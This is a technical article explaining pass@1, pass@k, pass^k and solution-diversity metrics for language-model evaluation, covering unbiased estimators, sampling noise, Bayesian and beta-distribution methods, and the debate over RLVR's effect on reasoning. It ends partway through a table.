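# Pass@1, pass@k and solution diversity as measures of language-model reasoning

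## What do pass@1, pass@k and solution diversity measure?

Pass@1, pass@k and solution diversity are ways of scoring a language model on problems it attempts more than once. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Solution diversity is the number of different correct solutions among the attempts. Researchers apply all three mostly to mathematics, programming and puzzles, where software can check the answers. Much of the recent argument about them concerns how one popular kind of training affects a model's reasoning.

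The measures exist because a model that gets the same question twice will usually give two different answers.

### Why repeated attempts differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next step from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Following the notation of *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a model π facing the problem x gives the answer y, which is L tokens long, with probability

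$$\pi(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\pi(y_i\mid\mathbf{x},y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for everything the model has written before token i. One different draw near the start changes the probabilities at every later step, so two attempts can part at the third word and never meet again. A *sample* is one complete answer drawn in this way.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. This is called *greedy decoding*, and in theory it makes every attempt identical.

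Commercial model services often return varying answers even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Rounding is part of the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of the graphics chips, or how many requests the system processes together, leads to small rounding differences in early tokens. In models that reason at length, these differences can grow into a different line of thought. Evaluators also cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists it among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. A success rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

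Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. They sample both the reasoning and the answer token by token, so two samples can reach the same answer through different steps.

A program or model called a *checker* then determines whether each sample is correct. For code, it usually runs unit tests, which give the sampled code inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with a known one.

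Checkers are also used in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts many problems, the checker accepts or rejects each sample, and training makes samples like the accepted ones more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 if it isn't. The *base model* is the model before the training being studied, so its earlier training can vary between experiments. Yue and colleagues started from models with only general pretraining for their mathematics experiments, and from models already trained to follow instructions for programming.

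### The three definitions

For one problem and fixed sampling settings, the *success rate*, p, is the probability that the checker accepts a single sample. Pass@1 is the success rate averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that the checker accepts at least one of k independent samples, averaged over the same problems.

Three programming problems show how far apart the two can lie. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the success rates of Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark of just these three, pass@1 would be about 0.36. With 100 samples each, Codex would be practically certain to solve the first two. On the third problem each sample fails with probability 0.995, so a hundred in a row fail with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself a hundred times,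 about 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of a solution. Pass@100 would be about 0.80. (These figures assume that p is known. From a limited batch of samples, evaluators use an unbiased estimator.)

Measuring solution diversity also requires a rule for when two correct solutions count as the same. A *solution class* is a set of correct solutions that the rule treats as the same. There is no single agreed score for diversity. *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) counts the correct solutions that differ in meaning, on problems where the model found at least one correct solution. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) uses the expected number of distinct approaches among a fixed number of correct responses, so failed samples are not counted.

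The names can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the share of problems on which at least one of n samples is correct, which is pass@n. A reader who took it for pass@1 would think the model far more reliable than it is.

### An example: making 24

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers to make 24, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, count 1,536 ways to order the four numbers and choose the three operators between them, without counting the different ways to place brackets.

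Let the numbers be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let three imaginary models each produce eight samples.

| Model | The eight samples | Successes per sample | Solved within eight? | Different correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1×2×3×4 seven times; one failure | 7/8 | yes | 1 |
| B | 1×2×3×4, (1+3)×(2+4) and 4×(1+2+3), once each; five failures | 3/8 | yes | 3 |
| C | one correct expression; seven failures | 1/8 | yes | 1 |

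The "yes" column is the same for all three. Someone who wants one answer and can't check it is clearly better off with Model A. Model B is more useful for collecting different solutions, even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

Model B's three expressions count as three solutions, whereas 4×(1+2+3) and (3+2+1)×4 would count as one. The puzzle site 4nums, in *Rules of 24 the math game*, lists exactly these three solutions for 1, 2, 3 and 4 and rejects the reordered version as a fourth. Its general rule, given on a separate page, is to replace the numbers with letters and treat two expressions as the same solution if they agree for every choice of whole numbers. Reordering a sum or a product never changes its value, so the two reordered versions always agree. Model B's three expressions all equal 24 only because of the particular numbers used. When every letter is 1, they equal 1,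 4 and 3.

Even this rule needs additions. The expression 2×3×4÷1 also makes 24, and as a formula in letters it differs from 1×2×3×4. 4nums has a special rule that treats dividing by 1 as the same as multiplying by 1. Without it, the puzzle would have more than three solutions, and the same model could get a different diversity score.

The two 1s in the last column of the table mean different things. Model A's seven correct samples were all the same, which is decent evidence that it tends to solve the problem one way. Model C produced only one correct sample, which can't show variety even if the model is capable of it.

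Pass@k is a probability, and one batch is a single draw from it, so Model C's "yes" was also partly luck. If its true success rate is the observed 1/8, all eight samples in a fresh batch will fail about 34% of the time, which makes its pass@8 about 0.66. If the other models' true rates also match their observed rates, pass@8 is about 0.98 for Model B and almost exactly 1 for Model A.

Model D writes 1×2×3×4 three times and fails five times. If B and D both have a true success rate of 3/8, they have the same pass@k for every k, including pass@1 and pass@8, even though B has found three solutions and D has found one. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k on a given problem depends only on p, so it carries no information about how the correct samples divide among different solutions. *SPECTRUM* (2026) states the same fact as a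 formal proposition. Measuring diversity therefore requires a separate count of the different solutions.

Real models behave much like Model A. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 204 Game of 24 puzzles with at least four solution classes each and drew 16 samples per puzzle. At temperature 1, the open model Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of about 96% but found only 62% of the classes. If 16 correct samples were spread evenly, they would find about 99% of four classes or 81% of ten. So unless many of the puzzles have far more than ten classes, the number of samples can't explain the shortfall, and the model must be repeating some classes of solution much more often than others.

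Fang and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 helped less than one might expect. Qwen3-8B's share of classes found rose from 61% to 63%, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 93%. In GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, the share rose more, from 60% to 67%, but accuracy also fell more, from 95% to 90%.

### How pass@k became a measure of reasoning

The idea of scoring a system on several attempts came from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turns pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into working C++. Their main score, the "success rate at B", was the fraction of test cases in which the system produced an acceptable program within B trials. Each trial consisted of compiling a candidate program and running it on tests. The system succeeded about a quarter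 of the time with its first choice and 44.7% of the time within 100 trials.

In those trials, the system of Kulal and colleagues went through candidate programs from most to least probable, skipped any it had already tried, and used compiler errors to decide which line to change next. The samples in the 24 example are independent of each other, so Model A can produce 1×2×3×4 seven times.

Chen and colleagues credited the pass@k metric to that earlier work and applied it to independent samples from Codex. Evaluators of code-writing models had mostly compared a program's text with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. The Codex team instead ran unit tests on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

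They acknowledged that pass@k assumes an oracle who already knows the tests and picks the best of the k samples. Without the tests, a user has to choose in some other way. A further-trained version of the model solved 44.5% of the problems when its sample with the highest average token probability was chosen, against 77.5% when the tests were used to choose. Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@100 requires only one correct sample per problem, so more varied samples can raise the score even if more of them fail.

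Repeated sampling then became a technique in its own right. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and defined *coverage* as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. For code, this is the same as pass@k. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults, one open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

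Brown and colleagues distinguished coverage from *precision*, the ability to pick the correct sample from those generated. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Methods that had to choose an answer without a checker, such as majority voting, improved at most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, so they turned almost none of the extra coverage into correct answers.

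Earlier work used pass@k to describe a way of using a model. In 2025, Yue and colleagues used it to measure the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity, because they wanted to know whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. They argued that average scores and greedy decoding measure this poorly, since a model may fail a hard problem in its first few attempts and still be capable of solving it. So they counted a problem as within a model's reach if any of k samples was correct, with k in the hundreds or more, and said explicitly that they were not measuring practical usefulness. They found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when k is large, which started a dispute that continues.

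The new interpretation has spread quickly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@256 as a proxy for the "observed reasoning capacity boundary". *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a trillion-parameter model as a first phase that expands the reasoning boundary, followed by a longer phase that sharpens the model within that boundary. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) calls coverage "the primary metric to quantify the reasoning capacity" of language models without arguing for the claim.

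Pass@k began as the success rate of a search procedure, and some researchers object to relying on it so heavily. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, find that it ranks models unstably when samples are few, and would instead rank them by an estimate of each model's underlying success rate. Rath and colleagues object that the field also treats pass@k at large k, usually without saying so, as a check that training has preserved a model's variety of solutions. Models B and D show why pass@k can't be used to check this.

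Pass@1 measures how dependable a single answer is, which matters to someone who will act on the first reply. Pass@k measures whether a model can find a correct answer at all, given enough attempts and a checker to recognise it. Solution diversity measures how many ways of solving the problem the model uses, which can't be inferred from the other two scores, however high they are.

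## How are the scores computed from a limited number of samples?

An evaluator cannot observe a model's success rate p on a problem directly, only that the checker accepted c of the n samples. The fraction c/n equals p on average, so it can be used to estimate pass@1. Estimating pass@k from the same count takes more care.

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and record whether any of them is correct. Chen and colleagues decided against this because the result can vary a lot between runs. Instead, they drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

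### Counting the groups that contain no correct sample

Suppose a model produces 10 samples on a problem, 2 of them are correct, and the evaluator wants pass@5. Any five of the ten samples could have been the five attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten. A choice fails only if all five come from the eight wrong samples, and there are 56 ways to do that. So 56/252, or 22.2%, of the possible groups fail, and the estimate of pass@5 is 0.778. In general,

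$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score for a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems.

The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value. Each group of k samples fails with probability (1−p)^k, so the average fraction of failing groups is also (1−p)^k. The groups overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its mean. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) adds that no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

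With 200 samples, the number of combinations is enormous (about 9×10^58 for k = 100), so Chen and colleagues simplify the formula to a product and multiply it one factor at a time. In the example, the failing share is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10), which is again 22.2%.

### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

The *plug-in* method puts the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the formula 1 − (1−p)^k, which gives 0.672 for the same ten samples. This value is exactly right if the true success rate is 0.2, but a model with that success rate won't always get two out of ten. The table lists the other possible outcomes.

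| Correct out of 10 | Probability if p = 0.2 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | at least 0.969 | at least 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.594 | 0.672 |

The plug-in method underestimates pass@k on average because the failure probability (1−p)^k is a convex function of p, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. One success too few raises the estimated failure probability by 0.263, while one success too many lowers it by only 0.160, so the two errors do not cancel out on average.

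*QuestA* (2025), a work on training models for mathematical reasoning, also uses the unbiased estimator, but says it avoids the shortcut because of excessive variance. In this example, the shortcut varies slightly less, with a standard deviation of 0.27 against 0.29. The better reason to avoid it is its bias, which averaging over more problems does not remove. Over 500 problems like this one, the random error of the unbiased average would shrink to about 0.013, but the shortcut would still be 0.078 too low on average.

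*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out the opposite mistake, in which putting a whole benchmark's average success rate into the formula can make pass@k too high when problems differ in difficulty. At the average success rate of the three Codex problems described earlier, 100 samples would almost certainly include a correct one, but the true pass@100 for those problems was about 0.80. Evaluators have to compute pass@k for each problem before averaging.

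### How many samples each problem needs

Pass@k has an unbiased estimator only if n is at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this limit from a theorem of Kolmogorov. An estimator assigns a score to each possible number of correct samples, and its expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Pass@k is a polynomial in p of degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p unless n ≥ k.

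Pass@k can be estimated from exactly k samples, but the estimate for each problem is then either 0 or 1, as in the literal method, because there is only one group of k samples to examine. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the variance of the estimate at k = 1 and k = n. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 samples, they imply a standard deviation of 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100. Some evaluators therefore draw more than k samples. *QuestA*, for example, used at least 2k samples for pass@k.

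Kazdan and colleagues also point out that estimates at different values of k are not independent, since they all come from the same counts. This makes a pass@k curve smooth even when it is badly wrong. If ten neighbouring points all show one model ahead of another, they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### Which problems, and which samples?

A score can be off because the model was lucky in its samples or because the benchmark happened to include problems that suit the model. Whether the choice of problems matters depends on what the score is for. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish a model's score on one fixed benchmark from its performance on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark represents. More samples can make the benchmark score as precise as needed, but they don't reduce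 the uncertainty about problems outside the benchmark.

For pass@1, with M problems and N samples on each, they show that the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

where τ² is the variance of the success rate from problem to problem, and the fraction with N is the noise from sampling. Their example population helps here: a model has a success rate of 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so τ² is 0.0675 and the average of p(1−p) is 0.16. Spending 1,000 samples on 100 problems, ten each, gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Infinitely many samples on those 100 problems would reduce it only to 2.6. Spending the same 1,000 samples on 1,000 problems, one each, gives 1.5.

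Yang applies the same reasoning to the difference in pass@k between a base model and a trained version tested on the same m problems:

$$\text{Var}\{\hat D(k)\}=\frac{1}{m}\Big\{\text{Var}(\Delta_i(k))+\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\psi_i(k)\mid p_i,q_i)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\hat D(k)$ is the measured difference, $\Delta_i(k)$ is the true difference on problem $i$, and $\psi_i(k)$ is the estimate of it from the samples. The base and trained models have success rates $p_i$ and $q_i$ on problem $i$. More samples per problem reduce only the error in $\hat D(k)$ that comes from noise in $\psi_i(k)$, while more problems also reduce the error that comes from variation in $\Delta_i(k)$ across problems.

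Spreading the same number of samples over more problems can make a real difference between models much easier to detect. Yang simulated evaluations of DeepScaleR, a small model trained with RLVR, to find their *power*, the probability of detecting that the model really does worse than its base model. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about a million samples spread over 4,000 problems (128 per problem from each model) gave a power of 0.88. The same number spread over 1,000 problems (512 per problem from each model) gave 0.49. For another model, ProRL, the difference was smaller, and Yang estimates that reaching a power of 0.80 would take 8,000 problems and 4.1 million samples.

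Many benchmarks use few problems and sample each one many times. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen et al., 2026) ran each model 100 times on 25 research-level mathematics problems and described the results as stable and reproducible. That is reasonable for those 25 problems. But a problem that a model always solves adds four percentage points to its score, and the seven models tested, since superseded, scored between 2% and 6%, so changing one problem could have reordered the whole table.

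Good problems of that kind are scarce, so an evaluator can't always get 4,000 of them. The formulas also assume that problems are independent draws from the population of interest. As Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge, benchmark authors often select problems deliberately. Sampling more attempts per problem doesn't correct an unrepresentative selection.

### The Bayesian alternative

In a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with an estimate that includes its uncertainty. For each problem, their method starts by treating every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n samples, the updated distribution for p has a mean of (c+1)/(n+2). For 2 successes in 10 samples, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.12. Averaging the means over all problems gives a score μ, and combining the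 variances gives its standard deviation σ. The method also handles graded outcomes, such as partly correct answers or refusals, by giving each outcome its own probability and weight.

An evaluator can use μ and σ to calculate a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the assumptions hold. To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference in their scores by the combined standard deviation. They treat the models as tied if the result is below 1.645, the threshold for 95% confidence in the ranking.

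With the uniform starting assumption, μ ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the Bayesian method adds intervals without changing the ranking. The intervals are useful because sampling error can reverse the order of two models with similar success rates. In a simulation with 30 questions, two imaginary models had average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621. Eighty samples per question gave the correct order only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 samples per question.

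Hariri and colleagues also ranked real models on four mathematics competitions, using 80 samples per problem, and measured how many samples it took for the ranking to settle. On HMMT 2025, the ranking by average accuracy settled after about 44 samples, and the ranking by the best version of pass@k after about 70. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by average accuracy did not settle within 80 samples. Allowing for ties at the 95% level, 20 models occupied only 11 distinct ranks there.

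The reference ranking in these experiments was based on average accuracy over all 80 samples, which is pass@1. The experiments therefore show that pass@k is a slow way to recover the pass@1 ranking, but not that it is a poor measure of what it is meant to measure. Some of the disagreement must be noise, but the two scores can also disagree when both are known exactly. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while another solves every problem with probability 0.3. The first model has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 0.5. The second has a lower pass@1, 0.3, but a higher pass@8, 0.94.

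Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no closed formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one. The credible intervals cover only random variation in the samples, so they shrink toward zero width as the number of samples grows, even on a benchmark of 30 problems.

Bayesian evaluation can also estimate pass@k, since the updated distribution for p implies a distribution for pass@k. But when k is large, the estimate can depend more on the starting assumption than on the samples. For a problem with no successes in 256 samples, the uniform assumption implies an expected pass@4096 of 0.94, which is far too confident. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a hierarchical model for error bars on pass@k, in which the results on all the problems inform the estimate for each one. The best methods for predicting pass@k beyond the number of samples drawn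 are also based on this approach.

### Predicting beyond the samples drawn

Yang shows why such predictions are hard with an example of two problems whose success rates are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. In 256 samples, the easier problem has no successes 77% of the time and the harder one almost always has none, so their results usually look identical. With 4,096 samples, the model would solve the easier problem at least once with probability 0.98 and the harder one with probability 0.04.

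Pass@2 can't be estimated from one sample per problem, no matter how many problems are tested. If half of the samples are correct, the model might have a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, which would make pass@2 equal to 0.75. It might also always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, which would make pass@2 equal to 0.5. A second sample per problem would quickly show which is the case.

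Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that in general, with n samples per problem, the pooled counts determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. For every k above n, there are two populations of problems that produce identical counts but have different values of pass@k. So the advice to favour more problems over more samples per problem applies only once n is at least the largest k of interest.

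How much this matters varies greatly between benchmarks. Singh and Singh took the success frequencies that Brown and colleagues had recorded over 10,000 samples per problem and treated them as the true success rates. They then calculated the full range of pass@1000 values compatible with 16 or 64 samples per problem, even if the number of problems were unlimited.

| Benchmark and model | Pass@1000 from the full record | Range compatible with 16 samples | Range compatible with 64 samples |
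|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems), Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K (school word problems), Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

The 64-sample ranges are surprisingly narrow, but they assume perfect knowledge of the counts, which a benchmark of 130 problems doesn't provide.

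To get a single prediction, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates are distributed. Evaluators commonly plotted pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extended a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues show that this method can predict pass rates above 100%. The method treats correlated points as independent, and it assumes that a pattern that may hold only for large k also holds for small k.

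They assume instead that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable and compute pass@k as its average under that curve. They also direct each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because at large k the easy problems are already solved and the result depends on the hard ones. On mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data, their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the values measured with 10,000 samples per problem. They could not test success rates below about 10⁻⁴, and they note that the method will converge to a wrong answer if the true distribution isn't close to a beta curve.

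Singh and Singh found a case where extrapolating from a smooth fitted curve fails. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B had a success rate of 0.0013 on one problem and above 0.2 on all the others. A curve fitted to 64 samples per problem barely reflected the outlier and predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while the estimate from the full record was about 0.2%. This changes pass@1000 by only a fifth of a percentage point, but it underestimates the rate of rare failures by a factor of about 200. On the other three datasets, the fitted curve overstated the unsolved share by 6% to 43% of its value.

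*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a mixture of up to four beta distributions and tests it on 104 model-benchmark combinations. With 10 samples per problem, this method predicted the average of pass@1 to pass@60 with a typical error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the plug-in method. The improvement was greatest on a set of 3,600 science questions and much smaller on competitions with a few dozen problems. With five samples on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Unlike the intervals of Hariri and colleagues, these include uncertainty from the choice of problems. Tironi and colleagues recommend the ordinary unbiased estimator whenever there are at least k samples per problem.

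Small differences between models are even harder to predict. Yang fitted a flexible model to 256 samples per problem and predicted how five trained models would compare with their base model at k = 4096. The measured differences all fell within the 90% intervals, but the intervals were about 0.06 wide, roughly ten times the size of the differences. Two of the five predicted differences had the wrong sign.

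Yang could check this because measuring at k = 4096 required 4,096 new samples per problem for only 700 of the 3,000 problems. After 256 samples per problem, every model had solved each of the other 2,300 at least nine times, so all the models were practically certain to solve those in any longer run. This took about 3.6 million samples per model in total instead of 12.3 million, and treating the 2,300 easier problems as ties added an error of less than 0.00002.

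## What does pass@1 say about how dependable a single answer is?

Pass@1 is an average success rate, meant to estimate how often a model's first answer is right, but researchers use the name for three different numbers. Some report the accuracy of the greedy answer, produced at temperature 0. Some draw one random sample per problem and report the share that is correct. Others average accuracy over many samples per problem and may call the result avg@n (avg@32 for 32 samples).

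*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. DeepSeek's pass@1 scores for its distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one, were averages over 64 samples per problem at temperature 0.6. The scores of two other models, LIMO and Oat-Zero, were also reported as pass@1 but came from one greedy answer per problem.

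### Greedy answers, single samples and averages

The greedy answer can be wrong even when most samples are right. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 40% of the time and with methods B and C 30% of the time each. If A always fails and the other two always work, the success rate of sampled answers is 0.6, but greedy decoding picks A and scores 0. If A is the only method that works, greedy decoding scores 1 and the success rate of sampled answers is 0.4. Repeating the greedy run rarely changes either score.

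*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding scored higher than the average of several samples on most benchmarks, but it can score much lower for models that reason at length. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), the greedy and averaged scores differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math but by 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which tended to repeat itself without finishing under greedy decoding. *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, averages 16 samples for reasoning models for the same reason.

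A single random sample per problem has no such bias, but it is very noisy on a small benchmark. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model's success rate is 0.5 on every problem, the score from one run has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, the maximum for independent samples. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but the higher ones exceed that maximum and are probably ranges.

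Averaging over several runs divides this noise by the square root of the number of runs. Ten runs reduce the 9.1 points to 2.9, and 32 runs reduce it to 1.6. In practice the noise is usually lower, because problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solves contribute little. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points when its 32-sample evaluations on 30 AIME problems were repeated with different seeds.

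Noise this large can hide progress or be mistaken for it. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other researchers had made by further training a small DeepSeek model. The improvements all fell within the range of scores that the original model produced by chance. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size. Changing the temperature also moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved one by up to 8.

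Evaluations of *agents*, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, often have the same weakness. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

### Different models with the same average

Two very different models can have the same pass@1, even when it is measured perfectly. A model that scores 0.5 may be erratic, solving every problem half the time, or steady, always solving the same half of the problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show that pass@1 hides differences in reliability. If each model tries a randomly chosen problem twice, the erratic one is right both times in a quarter of cases and the steady one in half. Users can also learn which problems to trust the steady model with, but they can't do this for the erratic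 one.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The erratic model scores 0 and the steady one scores 1. A model that always fails would also score 1, so outcome consistency is only informative alongside an accuracy score.

Real agents also differ in this way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the company's database in exactly the required state. A few tasks also had requirements for the final message to the customer.

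| Agent | Pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The pass@1 scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate, but Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it solved on every attempt and more than twice as many that it failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra has a clearly lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4, but a company that knew in advance which tasks each agent could handle could give far more tasks to Astra than to GPT-5.4.

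These counts slightly overstate how dependable the agents are. Milletarì and Kundu point out that passing every run doesn't prove that an agent's success rate is exactly 1. An agent with a success rate of 0.95 on a task will pass all 20 runs 36% of the time. But some of the variation came from outside the agents. Another language model played the customer and worded its replies differently from run to run, and technical errors counted as failures.

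### Measures of repeated success

*Pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k independent samples are correct, averaged over problems. For a problem with success rate p, it is p^k. With p = 0.9, pass@8 is almost exactly 1, but pass^8 is 0.43. To reach a pass^8 of 0.9, a model needs a success rate of about 0.987 on every problem.

The unbiased estimator uses the same counting argument as the one for pass@k:

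$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 8 of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only correct samples, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.222. The plug-in method is biased here too, but upwards, because p^k is a convex function of p. For a task with 19 successes in 20 runs, the plug-in estimate of pass^20 is 0.36 and the unbiased estimate is 0. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in method because the unbiased estimate is 0 for every task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to compare models on difficult tasks. They report a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4, although it solved only 25.2% of the tasks in all 20 runs.

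*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, to test customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly for every customer. The best agent tested, based on GPT-4o, completed about 61% of 115 retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. So it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

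Requiring every sample to be correct is a harsh standard when k is large. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed *G-Pass@k*, the probability that at least a stated share τ of k samples is correct:

$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=\lceil\tau k\rceil}^{c}\frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Each term is the fraction of groups of k samples that contain exactly j correct ones, and the sum runs over every j that meets the threshold. At τ = 1 the measure is pass^k, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes pass@k. For a problem with a success rate of 0.9, at least six of eight samples are correct with probability 0.96, compared with 0.43 for all eight. (Dragoi and colleagues' Cover@τ is a close relative that applies the threshold to the success rate itself.)

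Liu and colleagues drew 48 samples per problem on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems, and computed G-Pass@16. These are some of their results for models that are now old:

| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least half of 16 correct | At least three quarters correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
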